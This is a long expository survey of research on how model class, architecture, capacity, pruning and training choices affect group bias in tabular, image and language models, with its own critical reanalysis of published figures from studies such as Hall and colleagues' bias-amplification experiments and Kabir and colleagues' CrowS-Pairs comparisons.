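On larger datasets, trees do not keep the advantage they had in the seven-classifier experiment. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) trained logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting and a neural network on the Adult dataset. In the data, the share of women with a high income is 0.36 times the share of men. All four models lowered this ratio in their predictions, widening the existing disparity. For ethnic origin, where the ratio in the data is 0.60, the decision tree was the only model that did not lower it. This tree was limited to a depth of five, unlike the unrestricted tree in the seven-classifier experiment.

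Besse and colleagues retested all the models except the neural network after removing the gender column and found almost no change. Training separate models for men and women helped logistic regression and the decision tree more than it helped boosting. They suggest that boosting gains less because it can already represent complicated relations between the features. Here, model class mainly affected how each model responded to a change.

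Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated a loan market whose bias they could control in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*. Applicants in group A were generally wealthier than those in group B and more likely to have a job. In some scenarios the simulation also raised group A's qualification scores and lowered group B's, by up to 60%. They trained two models on the data. XGBoost, a boosting program, received all the data in a single batch, while a Hoeffding tree, a single tree that grows as new cases arrive, learned online from 100 cases at a time.

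With equal group sizes and no added prejudice, the batch model approved 95% of the group A applicants whose recorded outcome was an approval, and 83% of those in group B. Under the strongest prejudice, these figures were 93% and 27%. Accuracy for group B was still 94%, because nearly everyone in the group had been refused and the model predicted refusals well. The 27% is imprecise because it represents about 8 of 30 people.

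The online learner also favoured group A, and its gaps between groups were most prominent when the prejudice was strong. The two learners differ in both the number of trees and how they receive data, so the simulation cannot show which difference matters. It also cannot show how trees compare with other model classes, because both learners are tree-based.

A model class can also be the fairest under one kind of data bias and the least fair under another. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz et al., 2022) tested six algorithms, each with 50 combinations of settings, on more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a European bank. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent, and the study assigned each one to an artificial group. Because a false alarm denies an honest applicant an account, the study compared the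 groups' false-positive rates as well as the share of fraud missed in each.

Pombal and colleagues found that random forests were the fairest models when one group simply had a higher fraud rate. They then made the fraud rates equal but added two features that made fraud easier to detect in one group than in the other. Random forests became the least fair models, and their results varied most across versions of the data. Hiding the group from the models balanced the error rates in the first case but widened the false-positive gap in the second. A bank that chose random forests because of a fairness test on one product could therefore get the opposite result on another.

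### Boosted trees, neural networks and foundation models

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) is the broadest comparison of trees with neural networks. It covers more than 340,000 configurations of 17 types of model, trained on eight datasets, and measures accuracy in whichever group each model served worst. Among the most accurate versions of each type, boosted trees and random forests did at least as well on this measure as every other type, including neural networks trained specifically to protect the worst-served group. The experiments do not identify the cause. Gardner and colleagues think the likely explanation is the trees' strong overall accuracy on tabular data, which could come from the inductive bias of trees or from combining many of them.

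High accuracy in every group does not rule out underestimation. A model that predicted a low income for every woman in Adult would be correct for 89% of them but have an underestimation score of zero. The finding supports boosted trees as a default for someone who wants few errors in each group, but not for someone who wants equal selection rates.

Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative to boosted trees, are neural networks pretrained on many tables. Given the labelled rows of a new dataset as input, they predict the labels of other rows without further training. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tested three of these models on eight datasets and concluded that they can amplify bias despite their accuracy.

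*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) later compared such models directly with older ones, though the paper is mainly about training them to be fairer. It used 120 tasks from a 2018 American census survey, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states. The table gives averages over all the tasks for models without fairness correction. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps.

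| Model | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap, in points | Equalised-odds gap, in points | True-positive gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 10.6 | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 11.3 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 77.1% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 |
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model) | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |

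Kenfack and colleagues describe the foundation models as the most accurate and the least fair. These models do have the widest selection-rate gaps, but the widest gap is only 1.5 points larger than the narrowest, and the random forest has the largest gap on both of the other measures. Liu and colleagues' bound suggests that the foundation models' wider selection-rate gaps may simply reflect a closer fit to the groups' recorded rates.

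Two models with almost the same average could still differ widely, in opposite directions, on individual tasks. Each selection-rate gap has a standard deviation of 11 or 12 points. The paper attributes this to three random seeds, but a spread that large around an average of 120 tasks more likely reflects variation between the tasks. The older models also ran at their default settings, so tuning might change their order.

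### Settings, splits and seeds

Part of the apparent difference between model classes comes from how much tuning they need. Gardner and colleagues found that tree ensembles lost less accuracy under poor settings than the other models, both overall and in the worst-served group. Tree ensembles also took far less computing time to tune. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 configurations of XGBoost took one day on an ordinary processor, while 3,250 training runs of one of the specially trained neural networks took 58 days of graphics-processor time. A team with limited computing resources may therefore get better results for small groups from trees, even if a well-tuned neural network could match them.

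Chance can produce a gap between groups even when the data contain no bias. In one test, Pombal and colleagues randomly assigned 99% of applicants to one group and 1% to the other. The models were fair on average over ten such assignments, but some assignments produced large gaps, in either direction. A developer with only one dataset could easily mistake a gap like this for a property of the model.

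In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) compared the influence of model type with that of other choices. They predicted which low-income Americans have public health insurance, varying nine decisions, including which features to drop, how to group ages, how to split the data into training and test sets, where to set the cut-off and which of four model types to use. They tried all 61,440 combinations, and the resulting equalised-odds gaps between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1, the measure's full range.

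The method of splitting the data explained 37.5% of the variation in these gaps, the cut-off explained 8.1%, and their interaction explained another 31.3%. For instance, flagging only a tenth of people gave the widest gaps when the split kept the outcome's proportions equal in the training and test sets, but the narrowest average gaps under every other way of splitting. Model type on its own was not among the ten most important factors. It appeared in several interactions on that list, but each explained less than 1% of the variation. Five repetitions with different seeds gave very similar results.

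These percentages probably understate the importance of the model, because two of the four model types were linear and all four ran at default settings. The gap was measured as the largest difference between any two racial groups, and the two smallest groups together made up only 0.33% of the data. Moving a few people between the training and test sets could change the gap greatly, so some of the variation attributed to the split may be measurement noise.

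Simson and colleagues also evaluated each trained model in 28 ways without changing the model, for example by merging the minority groups or by testing only on people from a single city. For 94.5% of the models, the largest gap was at least 0.9 larger than the smallest.

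## Experiments on image classifiers

Experiments on images tend to compare neural network architectures, while experiments on tabular data mostly compare different model classes. An image network also has to extract its features from pixels, so experimenters can test how the ease of extracting a feature affects bias.

### A dataset with adjustable bias

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built datasets in which they could set the amount of bias exactly. They started from three standard datasets of small images, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (animals, vehicles and other things). They labeled a random half of the categories positive and the rest negative to create a binary classification task.

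They then made two groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so any link between group and label was created by the experimenters. They inverted each positive picture with probability 1/2 − ε and each negative picture with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0.3, for example, 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative pictures are inverted. If there are equal numbers of each, 80% of normal pictures and 20% of inverted pictures are positive, a selection-rate gap of 60 points. In general, the gap is 2ε.

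The models were residual networks (ResNets), convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers that make very deep networks trainable. Most results are averages over 20 training runs, each with a new random choice of positive categories.

Hall and colleagues scored the networks with Wang and Russakovsky's measure of amplification. A network that ignored the object and classified by inversion alone would have a gap of 100 points. At ε = 0.3, where the gap in the labels is 60 points, it would score ½ × (100 − 60) = 20 points. This maximum falls to zero as ε approaches 1/2, because the gap in the labels itself approaches 100 points. The measured scores fit this pattern. Amplification was zero in unbiased data, generally grew with the bias, and fell to zero on Fashion MNIST when the bias was complete. On CIFAR-100 the score at complete bias was negative. Hall and colleagues suspect that the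 networks sometimes failed to detect the inversion. A network trained to detect it did so in 96% of CIFAR-100 pictures and in all Fashion MNIST pictures.

Maximising accuracy would produce some amplification, as Leino and colleagues' formula implies. At ε = 0.3, an inverted picture is four times as likely to be negative as positive, before considering the object in it. If the object's appearance favours "positive" by three to one, "negative" is still more likely. Such cases become rarer as the network gets better at recognising the object.

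### The V-shaped curve

To test how capacity affects bias amplification, Hall and colleagues trained versions of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, changing one setting at a time. They varied the depth from 8 to 110 layers, the width of the first layer from 4 to 64 channels, and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.00001 to 0.01. In all three experiments, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on either side. Networks with too little capacity could amplify bias even more than those with too much.

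Hall and colleagues measured the curve, but they can only conjecture why each side rises. They suspect that a low-capacity network can use only features that are easy to extract, and that inversion is the easiest one available. They suspect that a high-capacity network can extract both the object and the inversion, and that adding the group signal makes its predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss.

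Hall and colleagues checked the second explanation by comparing each network's confidence with its accuracy. Overconfidence and amplification rose together among high-capacity networks, but amplification fell as overconfidence rose among low-capacity ones. The results therefore agree with the conjecture for high-capacity networks, where it should hold, but the evidence is only a correlation, and they call the overall relation weak.

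Tuning for accuracy does not minimise bias amplification. A weight decay of 0.00019 gave the highest test accuracy, while 0.00052 gave the least amplification, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would regularise too lightly by a factor of nearly three. Accuracy also kept rising with depth and width across the whole range, even after amplification had started to increase. Hall and colleagues recommend considering amplification as well as accuracy during tuning, which requires group labels for the validation data.

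The left arm agrees with Blanzeisky and Cunningham's finding on simulated applicants, where stronger regularisation increased underestimation in every model they varied. They found no right arm. One possible reason for the difference is that inversion is an unusually easy signal for a large network to add to its predictions.

Training set size had a less regular effect. Beyond a certain size, larger training sets reduced amplification, as expected from the convergence argument. But amplification was also low with the smallest training sets, which were a tenth of the original size. Hall and colleagues suspect that networks trained on so few images memorised chance patterns and did not learn the link between inversion and label. Those networks were also the least accurate, so using a small dataset is not a practical way to reduce amplification.

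### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

Amplification also changed a great deal during training. Hall and colleagues followed 50 networks at ε = 0.3 and found that it was strongest early on, then declined as accuracy improved, apart from small rises each time the training program reduced its step size. Early in training, the networks were accurate on pictures whose label matched the majority label of their group. On the others, such as inverted pictures with a positive label, accuracy started very low and improved slowly.

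This looks like the preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues described. If so, the early amplification should depend on inversion being easier to recognise than the object. Hall and colleagues tested this by swapping the two roles, so that the network classified pictures as inverted or not and the kind of object defined the group. Early in training, these networks reduced the bias in the data instead of amplifying it, but most of that reduction disappeared later. Theories conflict on whether stopping training early helps disadvantaged groups, and the swap suggests that the answer depends on whether the group or the label is easier to recognise. In these experiments, stopping early hurt disadvantaged groups when the group was easier to recognise and helped them when the label was easier.

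A further test varied the difficulty directly. Hall and colleagues laid one CIFAR-10 picture over another according to

mixed picture = η × group picture + (1 − η) × class picture,

where the class picture determines the label. A faint bird might mark the group in a picture whose label depends on an airplane. At low η, where the class picture dominates, the networks dampened the bias. Once η passed one-half, the score began to climb, and it became positive at higher values. This is the strongest evidence in the study that relative difficulty matters, because η changes how visible the group is without changing how closely group and label are linked.

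Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, found a similar effect with handwritten digits. They trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones. In one version of the training data, the background colour matched the answer 90% of the time. In another, the position of a small box at the top of the picture matched it equally often. On balanced test data, the background correlation caused more bias than the box correlation.

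They also showed that whether more data remedies under-representation can depend on how a network learns. When only one picture in a thousand came from the disadvantaged group, a thousand times as much data in the same proportions helped an ordinary convolutional network little. The same increase in data improved a network with an added training objective meant to equalise the groups. However, each result rests on only three random seeds.

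None of these groups is a social group, and Hall and colleagues used only two groups and two labels. With real photographs, a developer usually can't change how hard it is to recognize group membership relative to the label. Measuring that difference would mean training a model to predict gender or race, which many developers would rather avoid. The finding is still useful as a warning about tasks where group membership is easier to recognize than the label, because that combination produced amplification in these experiments. If the invented firm began to screen applicants by video, group membership would often be obvious while qualification would not.

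### Convolution and attention

A vision transformer uses attention between image patches instead of convolution, so it can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer on. This might make it rely less on superficial textures such as skin tone, or help it pick up more cues to a person's group. Two studies reached opposite conclusions.

In *Biased Attention*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) trained four convolutional networks and four vision transformers to recognise CEOs, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. In the other, men made up 90% of the CEOs and engineers and 10% of the nurses and teachers. Over five runs per network, training on the skewed set instead of the balanced one lowered accuracy on a balanced test set by an average of 17 percentage points for the transformers and 11 for the convolutional networks.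 Mandal and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which lets a transformer infer gender from the whole picture.

Results varied widely around the averages. The convolutional networks lost between 6 and 18 points, and ResNet-152, which lost 18, did as badly as most of the transformers. The training procedures also differed. All eight networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Mandal and colleagues then retrained every layer of the transformers but only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks, so the transformers had more freedom to learn the skew.

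The transformers were also less accurate. The published losses imply that they reached only about 42% to 48% accuracy after training on the balanced set, compared with about 54% to 74% for the convolutional networks and 25% for guessing. If Hall and colleagues are right, a network that has trouble recognising an occupation will rely more on gender, whether or not it uses attention.

Mandal and colleagues made a better-matched comparison using CLIP, an OpenAI system trained to match pictures with captions, which is available with either type of image network. They had it choose among 100 occupations for pictures of men and women, and measured the share of its answers that went to the three occupations it chose most often. For women, the share was 59% with transformers and 52.5% with convolutional networks; for men, it was 48% and 46.5%. The difference was in the same direction as before but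 smaller. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias in CLIP may explain this. Another possible explanation is that both types of network learned from the same pictures and captions.

Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a study of software that distinguishes a live face from a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. They had some reason to expect architecture to have an effect, since an earlier search over face-recognition networks had found some architectures fairer than others. They trained three networks on African and East Asian faces and kept all Central Asian faces for testing. The error rate in the table is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected.

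| Network | Error rate, African faces | Error rate, East Asian faces | Gap, in points | Genuine Central Asian faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.10 | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S (transformer), pretrained | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.13 | 2.89% |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer), trained from scratch | 1.35% | 0.41% | 0.94 | 2.04% |

ResNet-18 is the proper comparison for the pretrained transformer. Its gap was slightly smaller than the transformer's 0.13 points, and its error rates were lower for both groups. Ntung and colleagues instead emphasise that the transformer's gap is 83% smaller than the 0.75 points reported for an earlier system, but the 0.75 is a difference in accuracy, not in this error rate, and the earlier system used hand-designed texture features instead of a neural network.

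The table also shows how the effect of pretraining can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. The transformer trained from scratch made 3.3 times as many errors on African faces as on East Asian ones, and restarting its training could lower overall accuracy from 96% to 92%. The two transformers differ far more from each other than the pretrained one differs from the pretrained ResNet. A researcher who compared only ResNet-18 with the transformer trained from scratch might have concluded that attention makes models less fair. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference between the transformers, because the one trained from scratch also had far fewer parameters.

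The models rank differently on the withheld group. Both transformers rejected far fewer genuine Central Asian faces than ResNet-18 did, and the one without pretraining rejected the fewest. Ntung and colleagues credit attention, which they think captures signs of a live face that do not depend on ethnicity. But much of the difference seems to come from the choice of cut-off. ResNet-18 accepted no fakes in this test, so its cut-off was too strict for these faces. At the cut-off where the two kinds of error are equally common, its error rate was 1.9%, compared with 0.9% for the pretrained transformer. A bank using ResNet-18 could therefore have avoided most of the false rejections by loosening the cut-off, provided it had some Central Asian faces to test on.

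### Larger networks

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested the effect of depth within one model family, using ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on seven datasets. The table shows the performance gap between the two groups in each dataset, in percentage points. Performance is the area under the ROC curve for the two skin-disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, and accuracy for the other five.

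| Dataset and groups | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 6.76 | 7.23 | 7.16 | 6.95 |
| UTKFace, race | 2.26 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 2.03 |
| FairFace, gender | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Facet, gender | 4.31 | 5.64 | 5.03 | 4.88 |
| HAM10000, age | 4.11 | 4.87 | 5.49 | 4.69 |
| Fitz17k, skin type | 2.92 | 2.60 | 2.35 | 3.63 |
| Waterbirds, background | 2.87 | 3.85 | 3.52 | 3.16 |

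Network size has no consistent effect on the gap. The gap shrinks steadily with size only on UTKFace, and by less than a quarter of a point. On HAM10000, the four networks differ by up to 1.4 points, but repeated runs of the same network have standard deviations of two to three points.

The one large effect was on Waterbirds, where networks must tell water birds from land birds and the background usually predicts the answer. On a scale where 100 means perfectly equalised odds, the score rose from 66.5 with 18 layers to 80.6 with 101, and overall accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. A deeper network may recognise the bird better and so depend less on the background, which would fit Hall and colleagues' account. Tan and colleagues caution that bias may be easier to fix in such datasets than in those with social groups.

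These results do not refute the V-shaped curve. Tan and colleagues measured performance gaps rather than bias amplification, and they may not have tested networks small enough to fall on the curve's left arm. Their smallest network was four times as wide at the first layer as Hall and colleagues' standard one. All their networks also started from pretrained weights, which could explain why weight decay changed most of their fairness scores by less than half a point, even though it had a large effect in the CIFAR-100 experiments.

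Pretraining raised overall performance, particularly on small datasets, but did not reliably narrow the gap between groups. The optimiser mattered more than size. Tan and colleagues compared the spread of results across four optimisers, six batch sizes (the number of pictures processed before each update) and four network depths, using five measures on each of the seven datasets. The optimiser produced the widest spread in 23 of the 35 comparisons. A study that compares two architectures under a single optimiser may therefore be measuring which one suits that optimiser better.

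Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Averaged over five datasets, the accuracy gap grew with size in the LLaVA family, from 3.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.3 at 34 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion to 2.1 at 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 at 27 billion. Tan and colleagues conclude that changing family improves fairness much more than changing size. Their averages for this gap don't clearly support that conclusion. The gap varies as much within the Gemma family as it does between similarly sized models from different families, although much of the variation within Gemma comes from the Waterbirds dataset.

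### Compressed networks and the role of data

Developers often compress a trained network to fit it on a phone. Pruning removes most of the weights, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. Because the training data stay the same, the data alone cannot explain a shift in errors from one group to another.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but it raised the false-positive rate by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, relative to each group's original rate. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies bias because it trades away accuracy on rare cases to preserve overall accuracy.

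The conclusion depends on using relative changes. Applying them to the original error rates gives the following approximate figures.

| Error | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned | Gap, full network | Gap, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| False negatives | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% | 43.6 points | 41.1 points |
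| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 4.8 points | 6.0 points |

Men's false positives rose by half, a large relative increase because there were so few to begin with. In percentage points, the gaps between men and women in false positives and false negatives both narrowed slightly, so the pruned network was a little fairer under equalised odds. The gap in overall error widened, to women's disadvantage. The full network already missed 63% of blond men, a much larger disparity than any that pruning added.

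Individual pictures provide better evidence that compression harms rare cases. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of compression and looked for pictures on which the networks' most common answer changed with compression. These pictures disproportionately had rare attributes. Their number varied by method, from about 400 with quantisation to more than 5,000 with 95% pruning.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) finds that moderate pruning can avoid the damage. With a different procedure that included further training after pruning, networks could lose up to about 90% of their weights without added bias. That study measured bias amplification, so the two results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that how a developer prunes matters as well as how much.

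Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that better data cannot remove all bias, because real-world data are messy and nobody can anticipate every feature that will cause trouble. Developers should therefore also consider how their own choices affect under-represented groups. These choices include how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, which typically adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. Hall and colleagues' experiments support this argument more firmly than the pruning figures do, because changing weight decay changed amplification while the bias in the data stayed fixed.

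A model choice can affect bias without being the main influence. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025) examined 131 CLIP models covering 26 pretraining datasets and 55 architectures. They applied 26 association tests, which check whether a model's internal representations place one social group closer than another to certain concepts. The pretraining dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and architecture had minimal impact.

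This is the broadest evidence that training data affect bias more than architecture does, but it comes from comparing existing models rather than training matched pairs. The 131 models cover at most about 9% of the 1,430 possible combinations of 26 datasets and 55 architectures. The tests also measure associations inside a model, which may not lead to unequal decisions. Finally, the result depends on which datasets and architectures people have built. If the datasets differ from one another more than the architectures do, they will explain more of the variation, even if an unusual architecture could have a large effect.

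For someone choosing among ready-made CLIP models, the pretraining dataset is still the better thing to check first. Ghate and colleagues found more bias in models whose training data had gone through sophisticated filtering meant to improve performance. Developers chose those filters, so bias that comes from the data can be partly a result of design choices.

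## Language models: same-text comparisons and inspection of their internals

Researchers can train very different language models on the same text, whereas ready-made models such as CLIP differ in both data and design. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained 81 n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short word sequences, and 162 small transformers, neural networks that use attention.

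### Two model classes trained on the same text

An n-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it. With n = 2, it uses counts of how often one word followed another in the training text. With n = 6, it looks back five words, and most runs of five words in a new sentence will never have occurred in the training text. Smoothing gives such unseen sequences some probability. The simplest kind, Laplace smoothing, adds one to every count:

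P(word | context) = (C(context, word) + 1) / (C(context) + V),

where C is a count from the training text and V is the number of distinct words in it. Add-λ smoothing replaces the one with an adjustable number λ. Kneser-Ney smoothing takes a little from each observed count and falls back on shorter sequences when the long one is missing.

A transformer can draw on every earlier word in the sentence. It also represents words as lists of numbers, so what it learns about one word can affect its predictions about similar words. Kabir and colleagues varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 6), the type of attention, and the number of attention heads (4, 8 or 16). Attention heads are the parts of a layer that each select which other words to use.

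Each model trained on about 1.5 million sentences from one of three copies of English Wikipedia, dated 2018, 2020 and 2024. Some models also trained on stereotyped sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The highest level of injection, which the paper calls 100%, added all 1,000 of these sentences, which made up only 0.07% of the training sentences. The middle level added a third of them.

The test was CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of similar sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other does not. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and 0.5 counts as neutral. These are the n-gram scores without injected stereotypes, averaged over the three copies of Wikipedia:

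| Smoothing | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.506 | 0.406 | 0.257 |
| Add-λ | 0.504 | 0.405 | 0.256 |
| Kneser-Ney | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.488 |

### Why the long n-grams score so low

Kabir and colleagues suggest that the fall to 0.26 reflects either a bias against stereotypes or instability in the longer n-gram models. Sparse counts are a more likely explanation. If a run of five words never occurred in training, both counts in the Laplace formula are zero, and every next word gets the same probability, 1/V. Add-λ smoothing gives λ/(λV), which is also 1/V. This would explain why the two methods have almost identical scores.

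Two sentences of equal length can then tie exactly. The score counts a pair as stereotyped only when the stereotyped sentence is strictly more probable, so each tie lowers the score. If about half the pairs tied and the rest split evenly, the score would be about 0.25. Ties should be rare when n = 2, because the single preceding word usually appeared in the training data. Kneser-Ney smoothing avoids most ties by falling back on shorter sequences. Scores are near 0.5 both when n = 2 and with Kneser-Ney smoothing, as this explanation predicts. Counting the tied pairs would show whether it is correct.

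Sentence length causes a related problem. Each word in an unseen context multiplies the sentence's probability by 1/V, here less than one in 500,000. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts the claim that women don't know how to drive with the claim that men do. The stereotyped version is one word longer, so a 6-gram model with Laplace smoothing will almost always assign the other a higher probability, regardless of what the training text contained about women.

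A score near 0.5 is also weak evidence of fairness. In another pair, a man spits out either Indian food or American food. A 2-gram model can only compare how often "Indian" follows "the" and "food" follows "Indian" with the same counts for "American". It cannot connect the food with the spitting, so it cannot represent the stereotype.

### Insensitive to depth, sensitive to data

Changing the number of layers or heads had no significant effect on the transformers' scores, with all correlations between −0.25 and 0.28. Kabir and colleagues therefore call transformers robust, but the transformers reacted much more strongly than the n-gram models to the injected stereotypes. The table shows average scores over all settings and all three copies of Wikipedia.

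| Models | Wikipedia only | With a third of the stereotypes | With all the stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Transformer, ordinary attention | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Transformer, sparse attention | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the architecture and the other the training data. An injected sentence changes an n-gram model's predictions mainly where a test sentence repeats a run of its words, and 1,000 short sentences contain few such runs. A transformer uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so the same injected sentences can change its predictions for many other sentences.

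What the transformers learned from the injected text is less clear. Their scores rose towards 0.5, so by the paper's standard, adding stereotypes mostly made them more neutral. Adding more stereotypes did not reliably raise the score. With ordinary attention and the 2018 text, it rose from 0.34 to 0.44 and then 0.48, but with the 2020 text it went from 0.47 to 0.51 and back to 0.47. The injected sentences were short, general claims about groups of people, which are rare in an encyclopaedia and common in CrowS-Pairs, so the transformers may have learned that style of sentence as much as its content. Training on 1,000 neutral sentences in the same style would have separated the effect of style from that of content.

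The finding about depth covers a narrow range of very small networks, with one network for each combination of settings. Hall and colleagues found that capacity did affect bias amplification in image classifiers, but they varied depth from 8 to 110 layers. Larger language models also score differently on CrowS-Pairs. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 57% for GPT-2 Small, 60% for GPT-2 Large and 66% for both Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. These models learned from different text, so size may not be the cause, but all of them prefer the stereotyped sentence more often than Kabir and colleagues' Wikipedia models do on average. A model has to learn a good deal about language before it can show most stereotypes.

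Sparse attention gave scores about twice as close to 0.5 as ordinary attention did, but the paper describes sparse attention in two different ways. The main text describes sparsemax, which sets small attention weights to zero. The appendix describes a fixed window of two tokens (words or parts of words) around each position, which would make each layer resemble an n-gram model. It is hard to draw a lesson about attention without knowing which design the researchers used.

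### Dates and benchmark items

Kabir and colleagues also attribute differences in bias to the date of the text. Transformers with ordinary attention scored 0.34 on the 2018 text, 0.47 on the 2020 text and 0.45 on the 2024 text. But the three collections came from separately prepared public datasets, whose average sentence lengths were 22, 29 and 15 words. Such large differences in length suggest the text was processed differently, which could also affect the scores.

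Kabir and colleagues used a direct count in the training text to measure how much more strongly "doctor", "engineer" and "professor" were associated with male pronouns than with female ones. The difference grew from 0.07 in 2018 to 0.12 in 2020 and 0.15 in 2024, while the models' overall benchmark scores did not rise after 2020. The count covers only gender and a few occupations, so the two measures need not agree, but the benchmark score is clearly a poor summary of the associations in the training text.

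Some CrowS-Pairs items are flawed as tests of bias. In one pair, people cater to a man because of his autism in one sentence and because of his kindness in the other, which compares a disability with a virtue instead of one group with another. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) catalogs such problems in fairness benchmarks. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences is also a problem, because a common group name can make a sentence more probable even if the model has learned no stereotype about that group.

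These flaws matter most for the results on separate kinds of bias. In every type of model, sexual orientation had the highest stereotype score and nationality the lowest. The sexual orientation score comes from 84 sentence pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.11. The published significance tests compare scores from many models, but all the models were scored on the same 84 pairs, so adding models cannot reduce the uncertainty from the choice of sentences.

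### Mamba and gendered words

Mamba is a newer alternative to the transformer. It reads text in order and keeps a running summary, h, which it updates with each token x:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

Both A and B depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each token contributes to Mamba's output. The method passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step so that the total stays roughly the same.

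They applied the method to models that identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography. For each biography, they took the five most influential tokens and counted the gendered words among them. They compared the results with figures Eberle and colleagues had reported earlier for three transformers.

| Model | Gendered words, surgeons | Gendered words, nurses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 14% | 24% |
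| T5 base | 10% | 11% |
| RoBERTa base | 1% | 6% |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Mamba, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that Mamba depends less on gendered words than the transformers do. But RoBERTa, also a transformer, has almost the same figures as the smaller Mamba. The three transformers differ from one another far more than RoBERTa differs from Mamba, so attention is unlikely to explain GPT-2's high figures.

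Pretraining is a plausible alternative explanation. The models learned from different text, and GPT-2 and Mamba learned to predict the next token, while RoBERTa and T5 learned to fill in missing ones. The explanation methods must also have differed, since MambaLRP uses rules designed for Mamba's components. The larger Mamba relied on gendered words less than the smaller one. This is a closer comparison, but it involves only two models.

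### Finding bias inside a network

A reader can see the split on group in the invented firm's deeper decision tree and the weight that a linear model puts on group membership. Proxies complicate this, because many small weights can together stand in for group. Each weight still belongs to a named feature, though, whereas the units inside a neural network have no such names.

As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), each transformer layer adds to a running representation of every token in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward block transforms each token's representation separately. A single neuron in that block may respond to several unrelated concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

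Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. Suppose changing "he" to "she" in a job application lowers its score by ten points. A researcher then keeps "he" in the application but replaces one attention head's output with the output it would have had for "she". Replacing an internal value this way is called activation patching. If the score falls by four points, that head carries four points of the effect. Components interact, so their separate effects need not add up to ten.

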